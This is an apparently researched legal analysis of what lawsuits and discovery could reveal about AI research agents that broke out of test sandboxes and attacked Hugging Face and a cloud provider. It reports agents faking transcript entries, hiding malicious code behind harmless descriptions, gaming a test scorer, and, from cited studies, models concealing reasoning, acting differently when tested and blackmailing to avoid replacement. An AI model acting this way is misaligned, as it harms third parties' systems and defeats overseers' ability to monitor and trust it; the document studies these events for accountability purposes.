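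In a civil suit, the compensation a developer owes can depend on whom the supervisor works for. McGee was Tesla's customer, so his share of the fault reduced the amount Tesla owed. An employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work, so OpenAI could not reduce its share by blaming its own on-call staff. The Benavides verdict is a better guide to what might happen when a business buys an agent, ignores its warnings and lets it damage someone else's systems. A jury could put most of the fault on the business and still punish the developer for a design that made inattention likely.

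Uber switched off the Volvo's automatic braking, much as OpenAI switched off its models' hacking filters. Each company had a technical reason, and each relied on another safeguard, which failed. Although the NTSB did not object to Uber testing an unfinished system, it criticised the company for removing the Volvo's protection without fully replacing it. A plaintiff could similarly argue that OpenAI's sandboxes did not fully replace the filters.

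**Records** may be better for agents than for cars in one respect, because an agent's chain of thought can include its stated reasons, while a crash snapshot contains only what the car detected and planned. But the Benavides plaintiffs recovered the file because the police had kept the physical computer. When an agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer may be the only one with the hardware. The victim's logs would show what the agent did to the victim's systems, but not the agent's reasoning or the warnings that the developer's staff received. Even with cars, recovering the data may be getting harder. Greentheonly says that Tesla has tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

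The NTSB can investigate without a company's invitation and can subpoena evidence, unlike the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face breach. An equivalent agency for AI could investigate incidents without waiting for a lawsuit. But its conclusions might be of limited use to victims, since federal law bars victims from using any part of an NTSB report in a suit for damages. They would have to prove the same facts again with evidence from discovery.

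## What courts have made AI developers hand over

Courts have ordered AI developers to hand over training datasets, millions of chatbot conversations, source code and employees' messages, and have made executives testify under oath. There is no public record of a court ordering a developer to give an opponent a model's weights or to let an opponent's expert run an unreleased model.

Most of these orders come from copyright suits in federal court. The three suits over the Hugging Face breach are in state court and follow California's rules, so the federal orders can guide the judge but are not binding. None of the three suits had a known discovery ruling by December 2026.

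### From the preservation letter to the trial

A lawyer who expects to sue often begins with a preservation letter, like the one 15 attorneys general sent OpenAI. Once the suit is under way, each side can demand documents and data, send written questions, and depose witnesses under oath. Either side can also subpoena outsiders, so California could ask Hugging Face for its server logs.

Suppose California demands every alert that OpenAI's monitoring raised between May 26 and July 20, along with the messages of the staff who reviewed them. OpenAI has 30 days to respond. It might hand over the alerts but object that searching everyone's messages would cost too much. Lawyers for both sides must first try to settle the dispute themselves, perhaps by agreeing to search the messages of 20 employees. If they fail, California can file a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order OpenAI to produce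 the rest.

The judge then considers proportionality, which in federal court means that the likely value of the evidence has to justify the burden of producing it, given what is at stake and which side has the information. A request for the alerts would almost certainly pass this test, but a demand for all 50 petabytes of records that OpenAI was searching through for other incidents probably would not.

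OpenAI could also ask for a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence. Some orders let only the other side's lawyers and outside experts read the most sensitive files. A party can withhold privileged material, such as confidential legal advice, but it generally has to list what it withholds so the other side can object.

If a party disobeys a discovery order, the judge can make it pay costs, treat a disputed fact as proven, exclude its evidence or, in extreme cases, decide the whole suit against it. Tesla had to pay what its opponents spent recovering crash data.

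The two sets of rules differ in several ways that could matter to the Hugging Face suits.

| | California state court | Federal court |
|---|---|---|
| When a plaintiff can first demand documents | 10 days after serving the defendant | Usually after the lawyers have met to plan discovery |
| What counts as relevant | Anything relevant to the subject of the case that could lead to admissible evidence | Anything relevant to a claim or defence |
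| Limit on burden | The judge must limit discovery if its burden clearly outweighs its likely value | Every request must be proportional to the needs of the case |
| Depositions | No fixed number per side | 10 per side unless the judge allows more |
| Deadline for a motion to compel documents | 45 days after the response | No single national deadline |
| Lost electronic records | No penalty for routine, good-faith deletion before a lawsuit was reasonably foreseeable | The harshest penalties require an intent to keep the evidence from the opponent |

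California's rules are somewhat better for plaintiffs, but they are not fast. If the state served its complaint on November 16, the day it sued, it could have begun demanding documents on November 26. OpenAI's response would be due in late December, and the state's motion to compel in early February. The motion requires more than three weeks' notice, so a judge would first rule on a contested demand in March 2027 if both sides used all their time. Judges in complicated cases often postpone discovery further while they set a schedule.

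### Training data and source code

In Tremblay v. OpenAI, authors alleged that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on their books without permission. OpenAI offered them only the documents of at least 20,000 words from a training dataset called English Colang. It argued that producing the whole set would be burdensome and would put the data on a less secure system. The authors replied that the partial set would not reveal every copied work.

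Robert Illman oversaw these disputes as a magistrate judge, a federal judge who often handles discovery for the district judge in charge of a case. On January 27, 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset, according to *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a note by the law firm Debevoise. The court let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical details out of the public record and required the two sides to file a stricter security plan under seal.

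In a similar suit, Kadrey v. Meta, the court ordered Meta to produce additional datasets used to fine-tune its Llama models. But it refused to make Meta produce the raw data, because the files were so large that producing them would have been unduly burdensome, Debevoise reports.

These rulings suggest that a judge might order OpenAI to hand over records of the training run that reinforced cheating in its research model, since they would clearly be relevant to whether the July breach was foreseeable. OpenAI would have a good argument for withholding the billions of web pages and books the model was trained on earlier, which would be much less relevant.

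Source code needs stronger protection, because a leak could help competitors or hackers. In 2024 the court in the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI let the plaintiffs examine ChatGPT's source code, but only in a secure room without internet access. Experts in such a room typically use a computer the developer provides, and can take away notes and a limited number of printed pages.

The Times' lawyers also searched OpenAI's training data on virtual machines that OpenAI had set up for them. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of their search results, and that they had lost about a week of work as a result. OpenAI blamed a change that the plaintiffs had requested. The training data survived, but when lawyers inspect evidence on the developer's machines, the developer's staff can affect their work. A judge could avoid this by having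 a neutral expert run the computers.

### ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other publishers claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and they wanted its conversations with users as evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to erase. The order did not give the publishers those logs. OpenAI objected that the order violated users' privacy, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. OpenAI could resume its normal deletions from September 26, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved.

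The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million, stripped of identifying details, and the publishers accepted. OpenAI then changed its offer and asked to search the sample itself and produce only conversations that involved the publishers' work. Andrew Lee, a lawyer at Jones Walker, thinks OpenAI had probably assumed it could control what the logs would reveal (Lee 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*).

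Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on November 7, 2025, and refused to reconsider in December. She reasoned that even conversations that copied no articles were relevant, because they could help show whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair. She also thought users were protected well enough because the sample was tiny compared with the tens of billions of stored conversations, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order covered what remained. Stein affirmed her ruling on January 5, 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026).

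OpenAI would have a weaker privacy objection to producing its agents' logs from the Hugging Face breach, since the agents were taking a test, not talking to customers, but a stronger security objection, because the logs may contain working attack code and stolen credentials. Plaintiffs could cite Wang's refusal to let OpenAI choose the relevant conversations. Searching the agents' logs only for words such as "hack" would miss an agent that described the same activity as debugging.

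A San Francisco state court has ordered a much smaller disclosure. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within about a week, Judge Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A judge can more easily order disclosure this quickly when one person is in danger and the evidence is in a single account.

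### Messages about the deleted book datasets

In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from a website called Library Genesis. The company turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them, and deleted the datasets in mid-2022. Authors suing OpenAI want to know why. If employees knew that the copying was illegal, a court might find that OpenAI infringed wilfully, which would raise the maximum damages to $150,000 per work.

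OpenAI's explanation for deleting the datasets changed several times. In March 2024 its lawyers wrote that it had deleted them "due to their non-use". In January 2025 an in-house lawyer testified for the company that lawyers had been involved in the decision, and OpenAI's counsel told him not to answer further questions about it. That June the company tried to withdraw its first explanation. By July it claimed that every reason for the deletion was privileged.

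On October 1, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce most of a disputed set of emails and Slack messages because they were not legal advice (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025)). On November 24, she also ordered it to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion. She held that OpenAI had given up its privilege by disclosing one reason for the deletion, repeatedly changing its position and denying that it had infringed wilfully.

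Stein reversed the November order on February 6, 2026. In *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2026) explains that OpenAI did not reveal any legal advice by telling the authors that nobody used the datasets. A company can also deny wilfulness without giving up its privilege, as long as it doesn't defend itself by saying that it believed its conduct was legal. OpenAI had promised the court not to use that defence. Stein agreed with Wang that there was too little evidence to apply the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege from communications meant to further or conceal a crime.

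The reversal left the October order on ordinary messages in place. OpenAI recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who say the versions are incomplete.

The October order may be the more useful precedent for California. Suppose an engineer wrote in June that agents had reached the internet and suggested stopping the test. That message is about engineering, so OpenAI probably could not withhold it just because a lawyer received a copy. A lawyer's later advice about the company's liability would be much better protected.

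Employees' messages can be very damaging even when they contain no legal advice. In the Meta case, messages that became public in early 2025 showed an engineer saying that downloading pirated books on a company laptop didn't feel right. Judge Vince Chhabria had refused to let Meta keep much of this material secret because he thought the company was mainly trying to avoid bad publicity.

### Testimony and personal accounts

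Courts have also made senior executives testify, including some who do not work for the company being sued. In March 2025, a federal magistrate judge ruled that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former senior researcher at OpenAI, had to sit for a deposition in the authors' case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. The plaintiffs in the Hugging Face suits could likewise question former OpenAI employees, even if they now work for a competitor.

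Testimony from one suit can become evidence in another. On May 21, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs depositions from Elon Musk's separate suit against the company, including those of Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026)). Wang thought the depositions might show inconsistent statements about how commercial OpenAI's work was. Similarly, if OpenAI's engineers gave depositions in California's case, LASST could ask for the transcripts without questioning the engineers again.

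Executives may have to hand over messages even if they keep them in another company's account. In a Texas lawsuit by Elon Musk's companies X and xAI against Apple and OpenAI, a federal judge refused to exclude Musk's Tesla and SpaceX emails from discovery (MacTech, *Judge nixes Elon Musk’s attempt to keep his emails out of discovery*, 2026). But US courts have less power abroad. In the same suit, Singapore rejected xAI's requests for documents from local companies.

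Apple obtained evidence from OpenAI unusually early in a trade secrets suit it filed in July 2026. On October 13, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to produce job interview materials for former Apple employees, within five days for those it had already collected and 14 days for the rest. He called Apple's worries about preserving some of the evidence "well-taken" (Schliep, 2026, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*). He also allowed three early depositions and access to certain private messages, but refused for now to give Apple access to OpenAI's hardware research (Cadena 3, *Un juez ordena a OpenAI entregar documentos de contratación*). A plaintiff who wants early discovery after an AI incident should therefore request specific records that might disappear rather than everything about how the model works.

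### What Musk v. OpenAI made public

Evidence that a developer hands over in discovery usually stays confidential until someone uses it in court. Musk's suit against OpenAI has made more internal records public than any other case against an AI developer because it went to trial, in Oakland in April 2026. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the organisation's nonprofit mission. The jury sided with OpenAI in May, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

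The published exhibits go back to a June 2015 email in which Altman proposed an AI laboratory where safety would be "a first-class requirement" (The Verge (2026)). Parts of Brockman's private journal about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company became public through the case before the trial. So did a deposition of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, about his 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Sutskever testified that much of his material came from another executive, Mira Murati, so the memo was partly second-hand.

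Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI board member, testified that the failures of the company's internal governance were a reason for stronger government regulation. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk was paying as an expert, gave his opinion on how a nonprofit should behave. He said that a product that needs a safety review has to get one, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

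But Musk's claims were about money and control, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, warned the lawyers not to turn the trial into a debate on AI safety (The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*). The records therefore contain much more about how OpenAI's leaders treated one another than about what its safety tests found. Two weeks into the testimony, a reporter had seen no conclusive evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). The Hugging Face suits make OpenAI's testing the central issue, so a judge would have far less reason to exclude records of its safety tests.

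### What the suits over chatbot deaths have revealed

Families who blame chatbots for a relative's death have made detailed claims about developers' safety decisions, but little of the public evidence for those claims comes from discovery.

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. In their First Amended Complaint, his parents accuse OpenAI of negligence, selling a defective product and violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which the Hugging Face plaintiffs also use. According to Dataconomy, they allege that OpenAI cut safety tests to rush GPT-4o to market in May 2024 and weakened its suicide protections in February 2025.

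OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his full chat history shows he had been at risk for years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides have the conversations, so a court can check what ChatGPT wrote, but it would need other evidence to learn why OpenAI changed its safeguards or whether anyone there objected.

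Later complaints repeat the claim about rushed testing. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team and that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a week. It quotes an employee who said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and a safety researcher who warned about "shiny products". Both quotations come from public sources, not internal files. The first appeared in the Washington Post in 2024, and the second is from a public post the researcher wrote when he resigned. To prove the allegation, the family would need the test schedule, the results and the messages of whoever approved the launch.

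Families can face discovery requests too. OpenAI asked Adam's parents for a list of everyone who attended his memorial, and any videos, photographs and eulogies. Their lawyers called this "intentional harassment". OpenAI could argue that friends and relatives might know about other causes of his death. A judge can limit such a request if it intrudes too far on privacy, but families considering a lawsuit can expect some requests like it.

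In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated Raine with other suits over ChatGPT and put them on hold until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). The new judge, Ethan Schulman, did not approve a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side until August. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 suits, and the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The cases do not appear to have made any internal OpenAI safety records public. They are in the same court as the Hugging Face suits, so Schulman's discovery rulings could influence the judges in those suits but would not bind them.

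Garcia v. Character Technologies ended before a trial could disclose much. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots. In September 2025, four months after a court let her product liability claim go forward, Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that she still had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because the company claimed they were trade secrets. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle her case and several others that families had brought in Colorado, New York and Texas, but did not publish the terms.

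Her complaint contains allegations about how Character Technologies designed its chatbots and about Google's part in the business, but no court decided whether they were true. Settlements give families money sooner and spare them a trial, but they can leave the most important internal records confidential. A state suing on the public's behalf may have more reason to insist on publishing those records.

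### The results by type of evidence

| Type | What courts have ordered | Main conditions | Closest equivalent for the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | OpenAI's complete English Colang dataset; Meta's fine-tuning datasets | Sealed security plan; no raw data from Meta | Tasks and rewards used to train the research model |
| Logs | 20 million ChatGPT conversations; one user's chats in a state case | Identifying details removed from the 20 million; protective order | Agents' actions, messages and chains of thought |
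| Messages | OpenAI's emails and Slack messages about deleted books | Lawyers' advice remains privileged | Staff discussion of the May, June and July warnings |
| Source code | ChatGPT's source code | Secure room without internet access | Code for the sandboxes, monitoring and test scorer |
| Testimony | Depositions of developers' executives; reuse of testimony from the Musk case | Witnesses need not reveal legal advice | On-call staff and the managers who let testing continue |
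| Access to a model | No known order for weights or an unreleased model | None yet | Supervised tests of the stored research model |

Judges may have the power to order access to a model, despite the absence of such an order. Both the California and the federal rules let a party test or sample electronic records, as well as copy them. Plaintiffs may have had little need for such an order. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, so experts in the Kadrey case could test them without Meta's help, and anyone can enter prompts into ChatGPT through a normal account.

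OpenAI and the Times negotiated terms for querying some of OpenAI's models. In late 2024 they were arguing over how many queries the company had to provide. OpenAI offered to cover $15,000 worth, at its retail prices, before the plaintiffs would have to share the cost. The Times estimated that it needed about $800,000 worth. A test that runs hundreds of agents for days, as ExploitGym did, could cost much more.

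A plaintiff who wanted to test OpenAI's research model would need the company's agreement or a court order. OpenAI would have good reason to object to releasing a copy, since a leak could give criminals a system that had already helped break into several companies. A judge could instead have OpenAI run the model in an isolated facility while each side's experts watched, so no expert would need to take the weights away. The plaintiffs could choose some of the tasks, and a neutral expert could record the results.

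## Whether discovery would show how misaligned a model was

California alleges in its November complaint that "the true extent" of OpenAI's legal violations and of the risk of future harm is unknown because the company has not been transparent and has made misleading statements, the Associated Press reports. OpenAI replies that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand its misaligned agents. In September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

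If the case gets far enough, discovery would probably show what the agents did and what OpenAI's staff knew. It is less likely to settle how misaligned the model was, because misalignment is a tendency and records show only what a model did on particular occasions.

### What California could ask for

Suppose the judge lets the case go ahead and California asks for seven kinds of evidence about the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Most of the entries below are estimates, because OpenAI has described only some of this evidence in public.

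| Evidence | Does it exist? | Has OpenAI kept it? | Is it relevant? | Would a privilege claim succeed? | Would the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | Yes | Mostly, with small gaps | Yes | No | Excerpts |
| Chains of thought | Yes, in the transcripts | Mostly | Yes | No | Thirty excerpts already; more if a party uses them in court |
| Monitoring alerts | Some | Probably | Yes | No | Probably, at a trial |
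| Safety test results | Very probably | Probably | Yes | Only if lawyers commissioned the test | Summaries |
| Earlier checkpoints | Probably | Unknown | Yes, to show what training caused | No | Almost certainly not |
| Staff messages | Yes | Probably | Yes | For legal advice only | A selection, at a trial |
| The model | Yes | Yes, encrypted | Yes, but OpenAI would dispute the need | No | Only the results of tests |

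### Transcripts and chains of thought

OpenAI showed its outside reviewers about 1,300 transcripts, so it could hardly argue that no outsider may read them. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the message board's activity. But most transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' virtual computers sometimes reset to an earlier state and lost the record of recent work. The reviewers also saw only one transcript from before July 6, so California would need to request those from May and June separately.

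The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, and OpenAI told the reviewers that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The reviewers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A judge could give OpenAI months to recover the rest, which would let the state compare what the agents were doing at each moment with what employees could see.

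Agents faked some transcript entries. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST". The fakes the reviewers found were this obvious, but the reviewers could not rule out more convincing ones. California could check the transcripts against logs from Hugging Face and Modal, a cloud provider where agents had taken over a customer's sandbox.

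OpenAI might object that the chains of thought are hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that their content is true. The objection would probably fail. In People v. Goldsmith (2014), a red-light camera case, the California Supreme Court held that images and data a machine generates automatically are not hearsay, because no person made a statement. The state would still need a witness to explain how OpenAI recorded the text.

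### Alerts, test results and checkpoints

Some of the alerts that California would want may never have existed. According to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it ran these internal tests without the safeguards it normally uses for released models, such as chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI thinks this monitoring would probably have flagged the agents' behaviour. That admission could help the state more than an alert would, because it suggests that OpenAI had a suitable precaution and did not use it.

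The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, so the state would need both the policies and the results of any tests those policies required. If a test in June had found that the research model often attacked systems outside its sandbox, OpenAI could not easily argue that the July breach was unforeseeable. A test that found no such attacks would help the company, unless the test was too weak to reveal them.

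Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, could show whether training taught the agents to use message boards. OpenAI says in its technical report that it trained the research agents while they accidentally had access to a message board and the internet. An expert could give the same tasks to the July model and to a checkpoint from before the agents had that access, then compare how often each looked for other agents. If only the July model did so, training would be the likely cause.

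Developers sometimes delete old checkpoints to save space, but OpenAI would struggle to justify that by the cost of storage. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes, while OpenAI was searching some 50,000 terabytes of records for other incidents. The 15 attorneys general had also told OpenAI in August to keep everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion, as quoted in MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

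### What the staff messages could settle

According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff who investigated the June 27 alert linked it to the agents' message board, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the board. Perhaps nobody told them. Messages and incident tickets from those nine days would show who passed the warning on and where it stopped.

OpenAI has published very little of its models' or employees' reasoning. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company's report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The employees' reasoning matters more for a claim that OpenAI ignored danger, and no outside reviewer has described it.

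### When an incident report is privileged

After a serious incident, a company usually investigates what went wrong, and the resulting report may be the most useful document in the case. The company can try to withhold it under attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, or under the work product rule, which covers material that a party or its lawyers prepared for litigation.

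In 2019 a hacker took data on about 106 million people from the bank Capital One. The bank already had an incident response contract with the security firm Mandiant. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement for Mandiant to do the same kind of work under their direction. Capital One later gave Mandiant's report on the breach to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In In re Capital One (2020), a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have needed a very similar report even if nobody had sued.

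The law firm Clark Hill tried a more careful arrangement after hackers stole a Chinese dissident's files from it. It said its usual security company had investigated for business reasons, while its lawyers had hired another firm, Duff & Phelps, to prepare for a lawsuit. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington found little evidence that the first investigation had produced any findings. Clark Hill had shared the Duff & Phelps report with its leaders, IT staff and the FBI, and appeared to have used it for every purpose. The judge ordered Clark Hill to hand over the report.

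Separate investigations for business and legal purposes can work if both are real. After its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target had one team from Verizon investigate for ordinary business purposes and another inform its lawyers. In 2015 a federal court let Target withhold most of the second team's work. An AI developer could similarly have its engineers write a factual report on how the agents escaped, while experts hired by its lawyers assessed whether the managers had been careless.

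OpenAI would have trouble claiming privilege over the investigation it has described so far. On July 21 it promised to publish a report, and it later said that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to validate its findings and identify changes that would reduce future risk. These are business purposes, like Capital One's. The private report by Wijk and colleagues would also be hard to withhold, since the reviewers were not working for OpenAI's lawyers.

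But Capital One, Clark Hill and Target were federal cases, and California's rules protect the company more in one respect. In Costco v. Superior Court (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a judge generally cannot make a party reveal a document to decide whether attorney-client privilege covers it. If OpenAI also ran a confidential inquiry through its lawyers, the state would have to challenge the privilege claim without the judge reading the report.

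Privilege does not cover the facts themselves. If an engineer told OpenAI's lawyers that she saw agents on the internet in May, California could not demand her memo to them, but it could ask her under oath what she saw.

### How a case can end before the evidence comes out

OpenAI can first file a demurrer, which argues that the complaint fails even if every alleged fact is true. If the judge agrees and the state cannot fix the complaint, the case ends without a trial. In California, a demurrer does not automatically pause discovery, though a judge can postpone it. A special motion to strike lawsuits that target free speech does pause discovery. The law exempts the attorney general's enforcement suits from that motion, so the risk of a pause falls on the nonprofits' suits, though an exemption for public-interest suits might protect those too.

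The case is more likely to settle than to end in a ruling for either side. OpenAI might agree to improve its sandboxes and pay a penalty before any manager testifies. The terms of a settlement with the state would normally be public, but the documents produced in discovery would not. Protective orders often require each side to return or destroy confidential files when a case ends.

States can ask a company to publish internal documents as part of a settlement. When tobacco companies settled with most US states in 1998, they agreed to put internal documents from the lawsuits online, and researchers have used them ever since. California could ask OpenAI to publish its incident records, with working attack code and private data removed, though the company might prefer to pay a larger penalty.

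**Sealing** keeps documents secret after a party files them in court. California judges can seal a record only if they find that an overriding interest, such as a trade secret, outweighs the public's right to see it and that a narrower order would not be enough. This rule does not apply to papers filed in a dispute over discovery. The judge could therefore have the agents' transcripts while the two sides argued over them for months, and the public might see none of them until a party used them at trial.

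A company can sometimes withhold evidence even from the other side in a lawsuit if it contains **trade secrets**. In Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court (1992), people suing over a tyre accident wanted the formula for the tyre's rubber. The appeals court refused to make the company disclose it because the plaintiffs had not shown that they reasonably needed it to prove their case. OpenAI could make a similar argument about how it trained the research model. To protect its intellectual property, it has already removed details of the training, the agents' budgets and the number of tests from Wijk and colleagues' public report. California would do better to explain why it needs a particular record, such as the rewards for tasks in which agents cheated, than to demand the whole training method.

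Advocates can also use the evidence that does come out to put pressure on officials. An advocate quoted by the Economic Security Project cited new evidence from a high-profile lawsuit when she urged California's attorney general to revisit his agreement with OpenAI.

### What the agents did and what they tend to do

Full records would still leave room to argue about how dangerous the model is. By the reviewers' count, 533 agents had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined it. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. Even if the total was only 20,000, the 700 attackers were a small share:

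700 ÷ 20,000 = 3.5%.

California could cite the first figure and OpenAI the second. Neither is a good estimate of how the model would behave elsewhere. Most agents never found the board, so nobody knows how they would have responded. Those that found it were copies of two models reading the same messages, so their decisions were not independent. At least one agent refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious, according to a passage reproduced in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

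The reasons for the attack are also open to dispute. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to fool the test's scorer and were generally inclined to help one another. They add that agents may have taken assignments from other agents as instructions. One OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain part of the behaviour, but the reviewers could not investigate this.

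The state does not have to prove why the models attacked to show that OpenAI tested them carelessly, but the reason matters more for the remedy. If the agents attacked because OpenAI gave them impossible tasks and a poorly isolated network, a court could order the company to fix its tests. If the model would break into other companies' systems whenever that helped it finish a task, better sandboxes would not be enough, and OpenAI's products might pose the same risk.

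OpenAI's agreement with the reviewers excluded three questions that would help to establish how misaligned the model was: whether the breach was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Discovery could help to answer the questions about the pattern and the training, because OpenAI probably has records of both. Only new experiments could show whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

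### How far to trust a chain of thought

Chains of thought are the most direct evidence of motive. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes using them to catch models cheating on its tests. METR found that the models knew the user did not want them to cheat and did it anyway. In an OpenAI experiment from the same year, Baker and colleagues had one model monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions.

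But models do not always write down what influenced them. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. An expert for OpenAI could cite this result to challenge almost any quotation from an agent.

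METR repeated the experiment with hints that were too complicated to use without working through them in writing. The models almost always revealed that they were using the hint. This suggests that an agent's reasoning is a fairly reliable record of its plans in a long, difficult attack like the one on Hugging Face. It is a weaker record of why the agent wanted to attack, since a model may not need to work out its motives to act on them.

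Training can make a model's reasoning less honest. Baker and colleagues found that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Developers therefore try not to reward or punish chains of thought, but some have done so by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the automated graders in some of OpenAI's recent training could see the models' reasoning. Anthropic had made the same mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. California would want to know whether graders could see the research model's reasoning when OpenAI trained it.

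The agents at Hugging Face were probably fairly candid in their reasoning. They worked hard to fake records of their actions but showed no sign of trying to fake their reasoning, and one wondered whether anyone logged its thoughts at all. OpenAI now examines chains of thought much more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That will produce more evidence about the next incident, but it may be less reliable if later agents learn that people read their reasoning and become more guarded.

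Someone also has to read all the records. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the code look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Both sides in a lawsuit would face the same problem, and each could accuse the other's AI of bias.

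### Whether the model knows it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test can get good results and still be dangerous. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

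A model can behave very differently when it recognises a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it said it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it said it thought it was in a test. The researchers did not control which belief the model formed, so the difference does not prove that the belief caused the behaviour.

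OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research came closer to showing a cause (Schoen et al., 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to deceive people or break rules secretly, and its rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested. When the researchers edited its reasoning to remove those mentions, it misbehaved more. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests. If OpenAI offered a similar result to a court as proof that it had fixed its agents, California could raise this objection.

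In the Hugging Face breach, the agents misbehaved although they knew they were taking a test and had read the paper that introduced it. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model will behave well because it knows it is being tested. OpenAI could argue that the agents attacked only because they were trying to pass, and that ordinary users' tasks would not provoke the same behaviour. California could answer that the agents knew Hugging Face was a real company, and that customers also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible.

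### Testing the model under a court order

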